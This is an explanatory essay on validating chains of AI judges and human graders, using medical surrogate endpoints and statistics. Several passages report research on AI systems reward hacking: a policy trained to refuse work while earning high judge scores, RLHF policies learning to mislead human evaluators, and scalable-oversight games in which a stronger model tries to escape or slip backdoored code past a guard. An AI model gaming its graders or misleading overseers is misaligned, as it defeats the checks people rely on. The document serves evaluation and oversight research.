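The plots also don't apply beyond the last step they cover. Wang's smaller Llama judge held up longer than a Qwen judge of the same size, but it was still getting worse after step 150. If the shop validates its judge over 1,200 steps and later decides to train for 3,000, it should save more copies and pay the panel again.

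## Work out what separately tested links say about the whole chain

Three links connect the shop's small judge to the reference judge, the reference judge to the panel, and the panel to customers' repeat contacts. Testing one link at a time is easier because the shop can compare two neighbouring measures on whatever training runs it has for that pair. Suppose the shop finds an R² of 0.8 across runs for every link, which would be better than most of the cancer surrogates described earlier. It still hasn't compared the small judge's gains with repeat contacts, and the small judge could fail that test even though every link passed.

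### Correlations along a chain

In the convenient case, each measure depends only on the one before it. Once the shop knows the reference judge's gain from a run, the small judge's gain doesn't help it predict the panel's gain. Likewise, once it knows the panel's gain, the two judges' gains don't help it predict the next measure. The correlations then multiply, and so do the R² values, so three links with an R² of 0.8 each give 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51 for the whole chain.

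That loss means that fewer changes score high enough for the shop to be confident they help. This example assumes that effects follow a bell curve around zero and that the shop measures them without error. With an R² of 0.8, a change must raise the score by 0.64 standard deviations for its risk of failing to help to fall to 10%, and 26% of changes raise it that much. With an R² of 0.51, a change must raise the score by 1.25 standard deviations, and only 11% do.

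Without the convenient condition, the range of possible results is wide, but we can find its limits with geometry. If we subtract the average from the small judge's gains in 20 training runs, we can treat the 20 resulting numbers as the coordinates of an arrow, and we can do the same for the other measures. The correlation between two measures is the cosine of the angle between their arrows, so a correlation of 1 means an angle of 0°, a correlation of 0 means 90°, and a negative correlation means more than 90°.

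A correlation of 0.8 corresponds to an angle of about 37°. If the reference judge's arrow is 37° from the small judge's, and the panel's is 37° from the reference judge's, then the panel's arrow is at most 74° from the small judge's. It may also point exactly the same way. The correlation between small judge and panel can therefore be anything from cos 74°, or 0.28, up to 1. In general, it lies in the range

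r₁₂r₂₃ ± √[(1 − r₁₂²)(1 − r₂₃²)]

where r₁₂ and r₂₃ are the correlations at the two links. The product rule gives the middle of this range.

| Links | Correlation by the product rule | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two correlations of 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.28 | 1 |
| Two correlations of 0.7 | 0.49 | −0.02 | 1 |
| Three correlations of 0.8 | 0.51 | −0.35 | 1 |
| Three correlations of 0.89 (R² of 0.8) | 0.72 | 0.18 | 1 |

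In the shop's case, shown in the last row, every link can have an R² of 0.8 while the overall R² is only 0.03. With an overall R² that low, the shop could release almost nothing based on the score. The correlation across a whole chain is guaranteed to be positive only if the links' angles add up to less than 90°. Two links meet this condition only if their R² values add up to more than 1, and three equally good links meet it only if each has an R² above 0.75.

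Even ordinary graders can produce a bad result. Suppose the small judge responds only to a reply's tone, the panel only to its accuracy, and the reference judge weights both equally.

| Training run | Small judge's gain | Reference judge's gain | Panel's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 3.5 | 5 |
| 3 | 6 | 3.5 | 1 |
| 4 | 6 | 5.5 | 5 |

The correlation is 0.71 at both links. Between the small judge's gains and the panel's, it is zero.

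### Which errors the small judge makes

Whether the product rule overestimates or underestimates the whole chain's correlation depends on how the graders' errors are related. Suppose the reference judge's gain in each run equals the panel's gain plus an error, and the error's standard deviation is half that of the panel's gains. The reference judge's correlation with the panel is then 0.89. We can compare three possible small judges in this setting.

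| The small judge's errors | Correlation with reference judge | Correlation with panel by the product rule | Actual correlation with panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own, of the same size as the reference judge's but unrelated | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| The reference judge's, plus as much unrelated noise | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| The reference judge's, twice as large | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.71 |

Of the three small judges, the one that agrees best with the reference judge is the worst guide to the panel's judgments, yet a team choosing by that agreement would pick it. A judge trained on the reference judge's labels probably resembles the middle row, where the product rule is exact. The pattern in the bottom row seems quite likely whenever two models share a weakness and the smaller one has it more severely.

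### Agreement along a chain

The rule is simpler for yes-or-no verdicts on single replies. Suppose the small judge agrees with the reference judge on 90% of replies, and the reference judge agrees with the panel on 90%. If the two sets of disagreements fall on different replies, the small judge agrees with the panel on 80%. If they fall on the same replies, the small judge agrees with the panel on every reply, because the two reversals cancel out. If they fall independently of each other, the agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%.

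Agreement across the whole chain is therefore at least 80%, and a third link at 90% would lower that minimum to 70%. By the same arithmetic as before, the measured difference between two assistants can be off by up to 40 points when agreement is 80%.

### The Prentice criterion along a chain

Even if each link meets the Prentice criterion, the whole chain also may not meet it. In the following invented example, both judges and the panel mark 100 replies from each assistant.

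| Small judge | Reference judge | Old assistant: replies (truly good) | New assistant: replies (truly good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | 30 (30) | 45 (34) |
| Pass | Fail | 10 (2) | 15 (3) |
| Fail | Pass | 15 (6) | 10 (10) |
| Fail | Fail | 45 (9) | 30 (6) |

Each link meets the criterion exactly. For both assistants, the reference judge passes 75% of the replies that the small judge passed and 25% of those it failed, and 80% of the replies that the reference judge passed are good, compared with 20% of those it failed. But of the replies that the small judge passed, 80% are good for the old assistant and 62% for the new one.

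The missing condition is that the outcome must not depend on the arm once *both* verdicts are known:

P(Y | S₁, S₂, Z) = P(Y | S₁, S₂)

where S₁ and S₂ are the small judge's and the reference judge's verdicts. Here it fails in the top row, because all of the old assistant's replies that passed twice are good, compared with 34 of the new assistant's 45. With this condition added to the criterion at the first link, the small judge would meet the criterion for the panel too.

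The two links still give the right average. Together they predict that a reply has a 65% chance of being good if the small judge passes it (0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 20%) and a 35% chance if the small judge fails it. These values predict 47 good replies from the old assistant and 53 from the new one, which is correct. But the shop runs into trouble when it acts on the small judge's individual verdicts. If it sends customers only the replies that the small judge passes, and hands the rest to human staff, the reference judge will pass 75% of the delivered replies from either assistant, but the share that are good will drop from 80% with the old assistant to 62% with the new one. To detect this drop, the shop needs the panel to mark a sample of the replies that the small judge passed from each assistant.

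### A chain in myeloma

Multiple myeloma is a cancer of plasma cells, a kind of white blood cell. After treatment, doctors can test the bone marrow for minimal residual disease (MRD), using methods that can detect one tumour cell among 100,000 normal cells. A patient is MRD-negative if the test finds no tumour cells. MRD negativity is a candidate surrogate for progression-free survival, which is itself a surrogate for overall survival.

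Drug developers wanted a surrogate they could measure earlier because the existing ones had become impractical. According to the FDA's *Minimal Residual Disease and Complete Response in Multiple Myeloma* (2026), newly diagnosed patients now live for a median of 7 to 10 years, and the cancer responds to treatment in more than 90% of them. Response rate is the usual measure for accelerated approval, but a trial might need an infeasible number of patients to show an improvement on 90%.

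In April 2024, the FDA's advisers voted 12 to 0 to accept MRD as an endpoint for accelerated approval, according to Healio's *FDA panel backs residual disease as reasonable surrogate endpoint in myeloma trials* (2024). The evidence was strong for individual patients but much weaker for treatments. BioSpace's *FDA Adcomm Backs New Surrogate Endpoint for Accelerated Approvals in Blood Cancer* reports that the FDA's reviewers agreed that MRD predicts how a patient will fare. Across trials, however, they called its association with progression-free survival "weak-to-moderate" and found no association with overall survival. An FDA statistical reviewer also said that the association with progression-free survival was weaker within subgroups of patients, CGTLive (2024) reports.

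The direct comparison found no association between MRD and overall survival, though someone who knew only that MRD predicts progression-free survival, and that progression-free survival predicts overall survival, would have expected at least some. As in colorectal cancer, this may partly be because patients whose disease returns have many other drugs to try. The FDA counts more than 20 approvals for myeloma since 2003. Patients also live so long that many trials may have recorded too few deaths to show an association.

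The vote makes sense because accelerated approval is provisional. One of the two research groups that had asked for MRD's acceptance wanted it used for early approval but not for confirmation, according to Oncology Nursing News' *FDA's ODAC Supports MRD as an End Point for Approval*. The group said its data did not support replacing progression-free survival in large confirmatory trials.

The FDA's draft guidance of January 2026 recommends much the same plan. The FDA prefers a single randomised trial that measures MRD early, to support accelerated approval, and then follows the same patients to measure progression-free and overall survival. Investigators should finish enrolling patients before they analyse MRD, because patients in the control arm may drop out if early results leak. They should also track overall survival to check safety, even when it isn't a main goal.

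The FDA also limits where developers may use the first link. It considers the data insufficient for maintenance treatment and for conditions that precede myeloma. The pooled analyses included no trials of CAR T-cell therapies, which use engineered immune cells, so the agency says it doesn't know whether the results apply to these therapies. According to RAPS's *Commenters seek clarity, expansion of multiple myeloma accelerated approval draft guidance*, some commenters asked the agency to add more examples and extend the guidance to other blood cancers.

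### Modelling several surrogates together

A statistician with data on a whole chain can fit one model to all of it. Bujkiewicz and colleagues did this for relapsing multiple sclerosis, a disease of the brain and spinal cord. New lesions on brain scans come first, relapses follow, and worsening disability is the outcome that matters most. They found 13 trial comparisons that reported treatment effects on all three.

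They fitted two models. One treats the endpoints in sequence and assumes that once a treatment's effect on relapses is known, its effect on lesions doesn't help predict its effect on disability. Under this assumption, the correlation between the effects on lesions and disability equals the lesion-relapse correlation multiplied by the relapse-disability correlation. The other model lets all three effects correlate freely.

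Effects on lesions predicted effects on relapses poorly, with a slope of 0.30 (95% interval −0.09 to 0.70). Effects on relapses predicted effects on disability better, with a slope of 0.48 (95% interval 0.11 to 0.88).

To see whether the extra surrogate helped, Bujkiewicz and colleagues hid the disability result of one comparison at a time and predicted it from the rest. Adding lesions narrowed the prediction intervals by an average of 5% in the sequential model and 2% in the free model, compared with using relapses alone. Even this small improvement could change a decision. For one large trial, the predicted odds of worsening disability, relative to the control arm, were as follows.

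| Method | Predicted odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Relapses alone | 0.62 (0.37 to 1.05) |
| Lesions and relapses, free correlations | 0.61 (0.37 to 1.01) |
| Lesions and relapses, in sequence | 0.61 (0.38 to 0.98) |

An odds ratio below 1 means a benefit. Only the sequential model rules out no benefit, and it does so by assuming the product rule. The two models fitted the data about equally well, so 13 comparisons were too few to show whether that assumption was true. The trial's actual result was 0.73 (0.56 to 0.95), so the sequential model correctly predicted a benefit in this case.

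In simulations by Bujkiewicz and colleagues, the model's 95% intervals contained the true effect about 95% of the time, even when the data broke the sequential assumption. But these predictions used the new trial's effect on relapses as well as its effect on lesions. A shop that has only the small judge's score for a new run has no equivalent measurement from further along the chain. It would also need past runs with panel marks to fit the model, so joint modelling makes better use of direct comparisons but doesn't replace them.

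### Judges that make the same mistakes

The table of three small judges showed how a shared error can make a grader look better than it is. Language models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers somewhat more often. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even across different companies and designs.

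Kim and colleagues then let one model judge the others by comparing their answers with its own. Such a judge passes a wrong answer whenever it makes the same mistake, and fails a right answer whenever it is wrong itself. The judge therefore overrated models less accurate than itself and underrated more accurate ones. Kim and colleagues advise measuring a judge's errors against the truth separately for each model it will grade.

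A judge may also favour models that resemble it. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured resemblance with a variant of Cohen's kappa that corrects for the agreement expected between two unrelated models with the same accuracies. Unlike earlier measures of shared error, it counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and takes account of the probability each model gave to each option. Across nine judges and 39 models, judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after allowing for the models' accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B as correct but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%).

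Using several judges helps less than one might expect. If k judges have an average error correlation of ρ, the average of their errors varies as much as that of

k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, each with labels from 100 people. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than 1 / 0.39, or 2.6. When all nine agreed, they matched the majority of people 90.9% of the time. Independent judges of the same accuracy would have done so 99.99% of the time.

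More recent models show the same pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) compared GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers. Each picked the better answer more than 90% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made the three judges worth only 1.4 independent ones. All three were wrong on the same pair 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. Ten smaller judges, tested on a larger set of pairs, had an error correlation of only 0.21 and were worth 3.5 independent judges. In up to 28% of samples of 100 pairs, a test that counted each of the ten judges' votes as a separate observation found a significant difference between two systems, while a test that counted each pair once did not.

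Some of this shared error may come from the labels. If a label is wrong, every judge that gets the pair right will appear to make the same mistake. Suppose three judges are each right 97% of the time, independently, and 5% of the labels are wrong. Each judge will then seem to be right about 92% of the time, with an error correlation of 0.59, which is close to what Hossain and colleagues measured. They found that flipping up to 10% of the labels at random hardly changed the correlation among the ten smaller judges, but those judges were wrong more than a third of the time, so a few bad labels would affect their correlation much less. If both judges disagree with the shop's panel about a reply, that reply is worth showing to the panel again.

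Graders of different kinds can still make correlated errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found such errors between language-model judges and judges called decision models. The paper lists shared training, overly literal reading and human raters' unstated conventions as possible reasons, but its data aren't enough to distinguish between them.

### How much a reference judge can catch

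Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the damage. If two judges wrongly accept shares p₁ and p₂ of the bad outputs, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the share that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ × √[p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)]

In the shop's earlier figures, the small judge passed 18 of the new assistant's 76 bad replies, or 24%. Suppose the reference judge passes 10% of bad replies. If the two judges' errors are independent, both pass 2.4% of the bad replies, so the reference judge catches nine in ten of those the small judge passes. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both pass 8.7%, and the reference judge catches fewer than two in three.

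The usual remedy is to take the reference judge from a different model family. Gorbett and colleagues tested this on 15 models that judged whether statements were true. In one set of results, based on the models' internal activations, pairing models from different families cut the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the activations, that share rose slightly. The gain was small because much of the overlap comes from the models' individual error rates, as the formula shows. A more accurate reference judge will often help more than a less closely related one. Among the leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested, those from different companies shared errors about as much as those from the same company.

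Part of the shared error can be detected without labels. Gorbett and colleagues ask both judges about a statement and its opposite, for example that 61 is below 72 and that it is above 72. A judge that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. If both judges accept both statements in 6 of 100 such pairs, they share errors on at least 6% of pairs. The shop could ask its judges whether a reply answers the customer's question, and then whether it leaves the question unanswered. This gives only a minimum, because judges that consistently accept the false statement and reject the true one look the same as judges that are right.

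*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) is a good example of how to report agreement between judges. It gave AI agents machine-learning tasks that each contained a way to raise the public score without doing better on a hidden test. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 then judged whether each of 1,258 submissions involved reward hacking. They agreed on 93.6% of submissions, with a kappa of 0.87. A third judge from another model family, GLM-5.2, agreed with each of them about as often.

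People also labelled 31 submissions, mostly difficult ones. In 23 of these, the human label was clear and the two judges agreed with each other. The judges' shared verdict matched the human label in 18 of the 23 (78%). Prasad and colleagues warn that this isn't an unbiased estimate of accuracy, because they deliberately picked hard cases and the judges may well do much better on ordinary ones. The sample is also tiny, with a 95% interval of roughly 58% to 90%. Still, five shared mistakes in 23 show that the 93.6% can't be read as the judges' accuracy. The judges also agreed less on tasks where the data contained nothing to learn, with a kappa of only 0.52, mainly because they drew the line between luck and cheating in different places.

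### Nested oversight

Some researchers hope to supervise very capable AI with a chain in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to calculate how often that would work. They treat each step as a game between an overseer, the Guard, and a stronger model that tries to get past it, the Houdini. Players have Elo ratings, as in chess, and the Guard's chance of winning is

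p = 1 / [1 + 10^((Houdini's rating − Guard's rating) / 400)]

In this model, as an AI's general ability increases, its rating as Guard or Houdini stays flat until it is able enough to play at all, then rises in a straight line, then levels off. Oversight succeeds only if the Guard wins at every step, so the overall chance of success is the product of the Guard's chances of winning each step.

Adding steps narrows the gap in ability at each step, but it also adds another probability to multiply into the overall chance of success. Suppose the final model is 400 points more able than the first Guard, ratings in the game rise one for one with ability, and a Guard has a 400-point advantage over a Houdini of equal ability. With one step, the Guard has a 50% chance of winning. With two steps of 200 points each, the chance is 76% at each step and 58% overall. With four steps of 100 points each, it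 is 85% at each step but only 52% overall.

Engels and colleagues estimated the ratings by having existing models play four games and then calculated the best number of steps for a 400-point gap.

| Game | Guard's task | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden enemy in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
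| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI from escaping | 9.4% |

Debate looks best, but a judge picking a side at random would succeed half the time, whereas random play almost never wins the other games. Larger gaps generally worsened results.

These figures are not forecasts, because the models played only single steps in simplified games and researchers prompted them to be deceptive. Multiplying the steps' chances of success is also valid only if each chance is measured given that the earlier steps succeeded. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that real steps may depend on one another, which could make errors grow or shrink. Three steps that each have a 90% chance of success have a 73% chance of all succeeding if they are independent, and anywhere from 70% to 90% if they are not. A Guard produced by an earlier round of oversight might also have flaws that an ordinary model of the same ability lacks.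 Measuring that would require building the chain and testing the overseers it produces.

### Test the two ends against each other

The working rule is to compare the first score directly with the last outcome for at least some interventions. For the shop, this means giving random groups of customers the models from several training runs and checking whether the runs with larger gains in the small judge's score led to fewer repeat contacts. The runs should include some that the small judge rated poorly.

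Suppose 30% of customers write in again within seven days. To measure each new assistant's effect with a standard error of half a percentage point, the shop needs about 16,800 customers for the new assistant and the same number for the old one. It could test four new assistants at a time against one shared control group. Twenty runs would then take five rounds of 84,000 customers each, or five months if each round lasts a month.

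This is probably cheaper than testing the middle of the chain. The shop already records who writes in again, whereas 1,000 panel marks for each of two assistants cost $20,000 per run, or $400,000 for twenty runs. However, some customers will get a worse assistant for a month. The shop should leave out any assistant that gives dangerous advice, and note that it did so.

A few direct tests can refute a chain, even though they are too few to establish an R². Suppose the shop multiplies its links together and concludes that runs above a certain score have at most a 10% risk of failing to help. It releases three such runs, and two fail to help. If the conclusion were right and the runs were independent, this would happen less than 3% of the time.

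Testing the links separately is still useful because it shows where to look when a direct test fails. If the panel also saw no improvement in the two failed runs, the problem is with the judges. The shop can then check whether the reference judge made the same mistakes as the small judge, which could happen if the policy had learned to exploit both. If the panel did see an improvement, the shop should find out what its experts are rewarding that customers don't need.

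## Check the grader at the top

The shop can test its whole chain against repeat contacts because it records them anyway. Many chains of graders have no such outcome to test against and end at a large model whose verdicts count as the truth because researchers have called it the gold standard. Each grader below that model may agree well with the one above it even if the scores have little to do with what users need.

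Stopping there is sound when the question is about a lower link in the chain, as it was in Gao and colleagues' experiments, and it saves a lot of money. Liu and colleagues trained their small judges on about 164,000 examples scored by GPT-OSS-120B. At the shop's price of ten dollars a mark, human scores would have cost $1.64 million, and the human graders would have disagreed with one another.

Some studies test judges against both verifiable labels and labels produced by other models. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* checks mathematics against exact answers and code by running it, but for open-ended questions it uses a vote of three models to decide which of two answers is better. Across its experiments, ordinary error accounts for about 90% of judges' apparent self-preference. Self-preference shrank with both kinds of label, so the voting models' own preferences probably don't explain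 that result.

### A policy that passed every automatic check

Liu and colleagues compared non-reasoning judges, which gave a score straight away, with reasoning judges, which wrote out an assessment first. All were trained from the Qwen3 family of models. Most of the reasoning judges had learned to write assessments by imitating the reference judge's written reasoning (distillation). The researchers measured each judge's agreement with the reference judge on 738 examples using Krippendorff's alpha, scaled so that 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. They then trained policies with each judge.

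| Judge | Agreement with the reference judge | Reference judge's marks for the trained policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, non-reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| The same, with a rubric for each prompt | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| 4 billion, reasoning, distilled | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8 billion, reasoning, distilled | 89.3 | Kept rising |
| 8 billion, reasoning, not distilled | 86.0 | Never became high |

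Agreement was a poor guide to which judge would train a good policy. The judge with the highest agreement produced policies that the reference judge gave low scores. The distilled 4-billion-parameter judge had slightly lower agreement than the plain 14-billion-parameter judge, but it produced a policy that the reference judge scored highly. A team that checked only the reference judge's scores would conclude that a small reasoning judge prevents reward hacking.

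The researchers also read more than 100 answers from a Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter judge. In these answers, the policy refused users' requests but still got the judges to rate the answers as good. Each check would have given a team the following result for that policy.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Agreement between the small judge and the reference judge | 85.9 out of 100 |
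| Small judge's score for the trained policy | Almost the maximum of 9 |
| Reference judge's score on 1,000 new prompts | High, and rising fastest late in training |
| GPT-4.1's verdict on creative writing, from the Arena-Hard benchmark | 89.6%, just above DeepSeek-R1 |
| GPT-4.1's verdict on Arena-Hard's hard prompts | 39.1%, above Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| People reading the answers | The policy refuses to do the work |

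The percentages are roughly the share of comparisons the policy won against a baseline model. GPT-4.1 took no part in the training, but it and the reference judge both come from OpenAI, so it was not a very independent second opinion. The lower score on hard prompts might have raised doubts, but another policy, trained with a judge that compares two answers at a time, scored 86.2% on those prompts in much the same way. A better clue was that an 8-billion-parameter model had apparently become one of the best creative writers in the world.

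Rewriting the reference judge's instructions to target the behaviour did not stop it from giving high marks. Distillation may have passed on the reference judge's weaknesses, so that tricks that worked on the distilled judges also worked on the reference judge. Or the distilled judges may have been harder to exploit, so the policy learned only tricks that worked on both. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations. The result isn't inevitable, since the policies trained from two other base models did less well on Arena-Hard.

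### When the reference is wrong

Suppose the reference judge is right about 90% of replies. A new judge that was always right would agree with it on only 90%, while one that copied it, mistakes included, would agree on 100%. No judge can score higher than the reference by this measure, and any judge that agrees on more than 90% must share some of its mistakes.

Doctors have the same trouble with diagnostic tests. Limmathurotsakul, Jamsen and colleagues (2010), in *Defining the True Sensitivity of Culture for the Diagnosis of Melioidosis*, imagine 1,000 infected and 1,000 uninfected people. The established test detects 60% of infections and gives no false positives. A new test correctly classifies 95% of the people in each group.

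| | Established test negative | Established test positive |
|---|---|---|
| New test negative | 970 | 30 |
| New test positive | 430 | 570 |

Of the 1,400 people who test negative on the established test, 430 test positive on the new one, and 380 of those 430 are infected. Anyone who takes the established test as the truth will count all 430 as false alarms and calculate that the new test has a specificity of only 69% (970 of 1,400).

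The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) reserves the words "sensitivity" and "specificity" for comparisons with a reference standard, the best available method of deciding who has the condition. For any other comparison, manufacturers should report "percent agreement", separately for positive and negative results. Poor agreement may mean that the new test is worse than the one it is compared with, or better, and the agency says there is "no statistical solution" to finding out which. By this rule, a developer who checks a judge against GPT-OSS-120B should report the result as agreement with GPT-OSS-120B.

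The FDA also warns against sending people only the cases on which two graders disagree, a shortcut many AI teams would find natural. Suppose the shop's two judges agree on 900 of 1,000 replies. The panel marks the other 100 and sides with the reference judge on 70. If the shop counts every agreement as correct, the reference judge seems right on 970 replies, or 97%. But if both judges are wrong on 72 of the 900, the reference judge is right on only 898, or about 90%. For another $1,000, the panel could mark a random 100 of the agreed replies and would probably find about eight errors.

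The same bias arises if the shop asks its panel to reconsider only the replies where both judges disagreed with the panel, because any change moves the panel towards the judges. The shop should also have the panel reconsider a random sample of its other verdicts.

### Estimating accuracy without knowing the truth

*Different latent class models were used and evaluated*, a paper on tests for campylobacter, lists ways to deal with an imperfect reference. Researchers can correct for its errors using outside data, or build a better standard from several tests or an expert panel. They can also use a latent class model, which assumes that the truth is a hidden category and that every test, including the established one, can be wrong. They fit the model by finding the error rates that best account for how often each combination of results occurs.

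A simplified version for three graders shows how this is possible. Assume that each grader is as accurate on good replies as on bad ones. Let d be twice a grader's accuracy minus one, so that d is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfection. If two graders make their mistakes independently,

2 × (their agreement) − 1 = d₁ × d₂

Suppose the small judge and the reference judge agree on 74% of replies, the small judge and the panel on 77%, and the reference judge and the panel on 86%. The three products are 0.48, 0.54 and 0.72. The reference judge's d is then √(0.48 × 0.72 / 0.54) = 0.8, so its accuracy is 90%. The shop can work out all three accuracies this way without knowing the truth about any reply.

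It depends on the two judges making mistakes independently, though. Suppose their true accuracies stay the same, but they share some mistakes and so agree on 84% of replies instead of 74%.

| | True accuracy | Estimate, independent mistakes | Estimate, shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small judge | 80% | 80% | 86% |
| Reference judge | 90% | 90% | 98% |
| Panel | 95% | 95% | 88% |

The method now ranks the reference judge above the panel because it counts every mistake the two judges share as evidence of their skill. Judges share many errors, so the shop should expect this result from two models and one group of people. With only three graders, it would have no data left over to detect the problem.

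Limmathurotsakul and colleagues had five tests for melioidosis, an infection common in Southeast Asia, so they could check whether the tests' errors were independent. The usual reference test is culture, in which a laboratory tries to grow the bacterium from a patient's sample. Of 320 patients in Thailand with suspected melioidosis, 119 had a positive culture. A first model, with independent errors, predicted that 49 patients would be positive on all five tests, but 69 were. The four tests other than culture all detect antibodies, and *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* gives tests that share a biomarker as a typical example of correlated errors.

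A second model allowed the results of those four tests to be correlated in infected patients. It estimated that culture detects only 60% of infections (95% interval 52% to 69%). The estimated specificity of the best antibody test rose to 98%, from 73% when culture was treated as the truth. Doctors' records of the patients' later progress suggested that between 48% and 74% had the disease, which is consistent with the model's estimate of 62%.

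Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, reanalysed the same patients under several assumed patterns of shared error. Their estimates of culture's sensitivity ranged from 60% to 74%. In their simulations, wrongly assuming that the tests' errors were independent biased some estimates, but treating the flawed reference as perfect was much worse, and understated the other tests' specificity by 10 to 20 percentage points. The FDA recommends reporting results from several models, because models that fit the data equally well can give very different answers.

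AI researchers have begun to use latent class models. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) applies one to repeated verdicts from a single AI judge. The method requires only that the judge accept right answers more often than wrong ones. One small judge accepted about 88% of right answers and 79% of wrong ones. A majority vote of its verdicts would pass most wrong answers, but the latent class model can in principle still use those verdicts.

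*A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* points out that all the tests must respond to the same underlying condition. This assumption worries me more than independence. The hidden category in the statistical model is whatever the graders have in common. In medicine that is usually the disease. For language models grading support replies, it could be whether the reply sounds as if it solved the problem. The statistical model would then estimate very accurately how well each grader detects replies that sound successful, rather than replies that solved the problem.

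### People can be fooled too

Human graders at the top of a chain may fail in the same way. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, with policies trained on two tasks. In one, the policy chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. People had three minutes to judge each answer or ten to judge each program. Groups of readers with no time limit determined which answers were correct, and full sets of tests, averaging 34 per problem, determined which programs were correct.

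Training hardly changed how often the policies were right, but it changed what people thought of them.

| Task and training reward | Rise in human approval (points) | Wrong outputs that people approved | People's verdicts that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% to 70.2% | 40.8% to 48.2% |
| Questions, reward model for this task | 6.0 | 41.0% to 65.1% | 42.9% to 58.5% |
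| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% to 47.9% | 31.3% to 45.7% |

People judged work from policies trained with the second reward less accurately than chance. They spent about as long on it as on work from before the training, so they weren't putting in less effort. When Wen and colleagues trained policies on the true answers instead, the policies improved and misled people far less often.

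The programming task also shows why a comparison with people can be too reassuring. The program earned its reward by passing the two simplest tests, which the researchers chose because people checking code tend to write a few simple tests. People's verdicts correlated at 0.59 with this reward and 0.63 with one another's, but only 0.49 with whether the program worked. A team that compared the reward with human verdicts would have found that it agreed with them almost as well as a second person did.

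These were small models and hurried graders, and senior staff who know the shop's rules would probably do better. The readers who set the true answers were also people, but they differed from the graders mainly in that they had as much time as they wanted and several of them answered each question. The shop's panel should have both advantages for the few hundred replies it marks, even if that means marking fewer.

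Giving people more time doesn't prevent every error. Recchia and colleagues told participants that a model was correct most of the time, but not always, and tested simple ways to help them judge its answers. In one study, 192 people discussed hard questions with a version of GPT-4 that answered 75% of them correctly. Some first read arguments for both possible answers, which helped when the model was wrong but gave no overall advantage. In another study, people did research online and became more confident in the model's answers, including the incorrect ones.

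Earlier results for such human-AI teams had been more promising. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that people had probably succeeded partly by knowing things the model didn't, an advantage that shrinks as models improve. As a simple precaution, the shop could withhold the judges' verdicts from the panel until the panel has given its own. It could also show the panel the best case for and against each disputed reply.

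Experts who avoid these traps may still disagree. If two of the shop's experts agree on 80% of replies, and they are equally accurate and make their mistakes independently, each is right about 89% of the time, and a majority of three such experts would be right about 96% of the time. But perhaps one expert marks a reply as resolved once the refund is on its way, while another waits until the customer has it. Adding experts won't settle that disagreement, so the shop has to write down what "resolved" means and have the panel mark the replies again.

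Human errors also distort measurements of the judge. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* takes human labels as true, and *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) explains that the resulting error rates describe agreement with the annotator. Suppose 62% of replies are good, the judge passes 90% of good replies and 15% of bad ones, and the panel passes 95% and 10%. If the judge's errors are independent of the panel's, the judge will appear to pass 85% of good replies and 21% of bad ones when measured against the panel's labels. The shop can correct for this if it knows the panel's error rates, but learning those rates requires a source more reliable than the panel.

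### How many human labels a judge can save

A team with a few trustworthy labels can use them to correct the average of many marks from a judge, as the shop could with its audit. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, worked out how much this can help when every mark is a pass or a fail. With unlimited marks from the judge, the best unbiased method needs

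1 − ρ²

times as many true labels as a team without a judge, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's marks and the truth. They then proved that ρ² is at most one half if the judge agrees with the truth no more often than the evaluated model succeeds at its task, provided that both rates are at least 50%. Such a judge can at best halve the number of labels.

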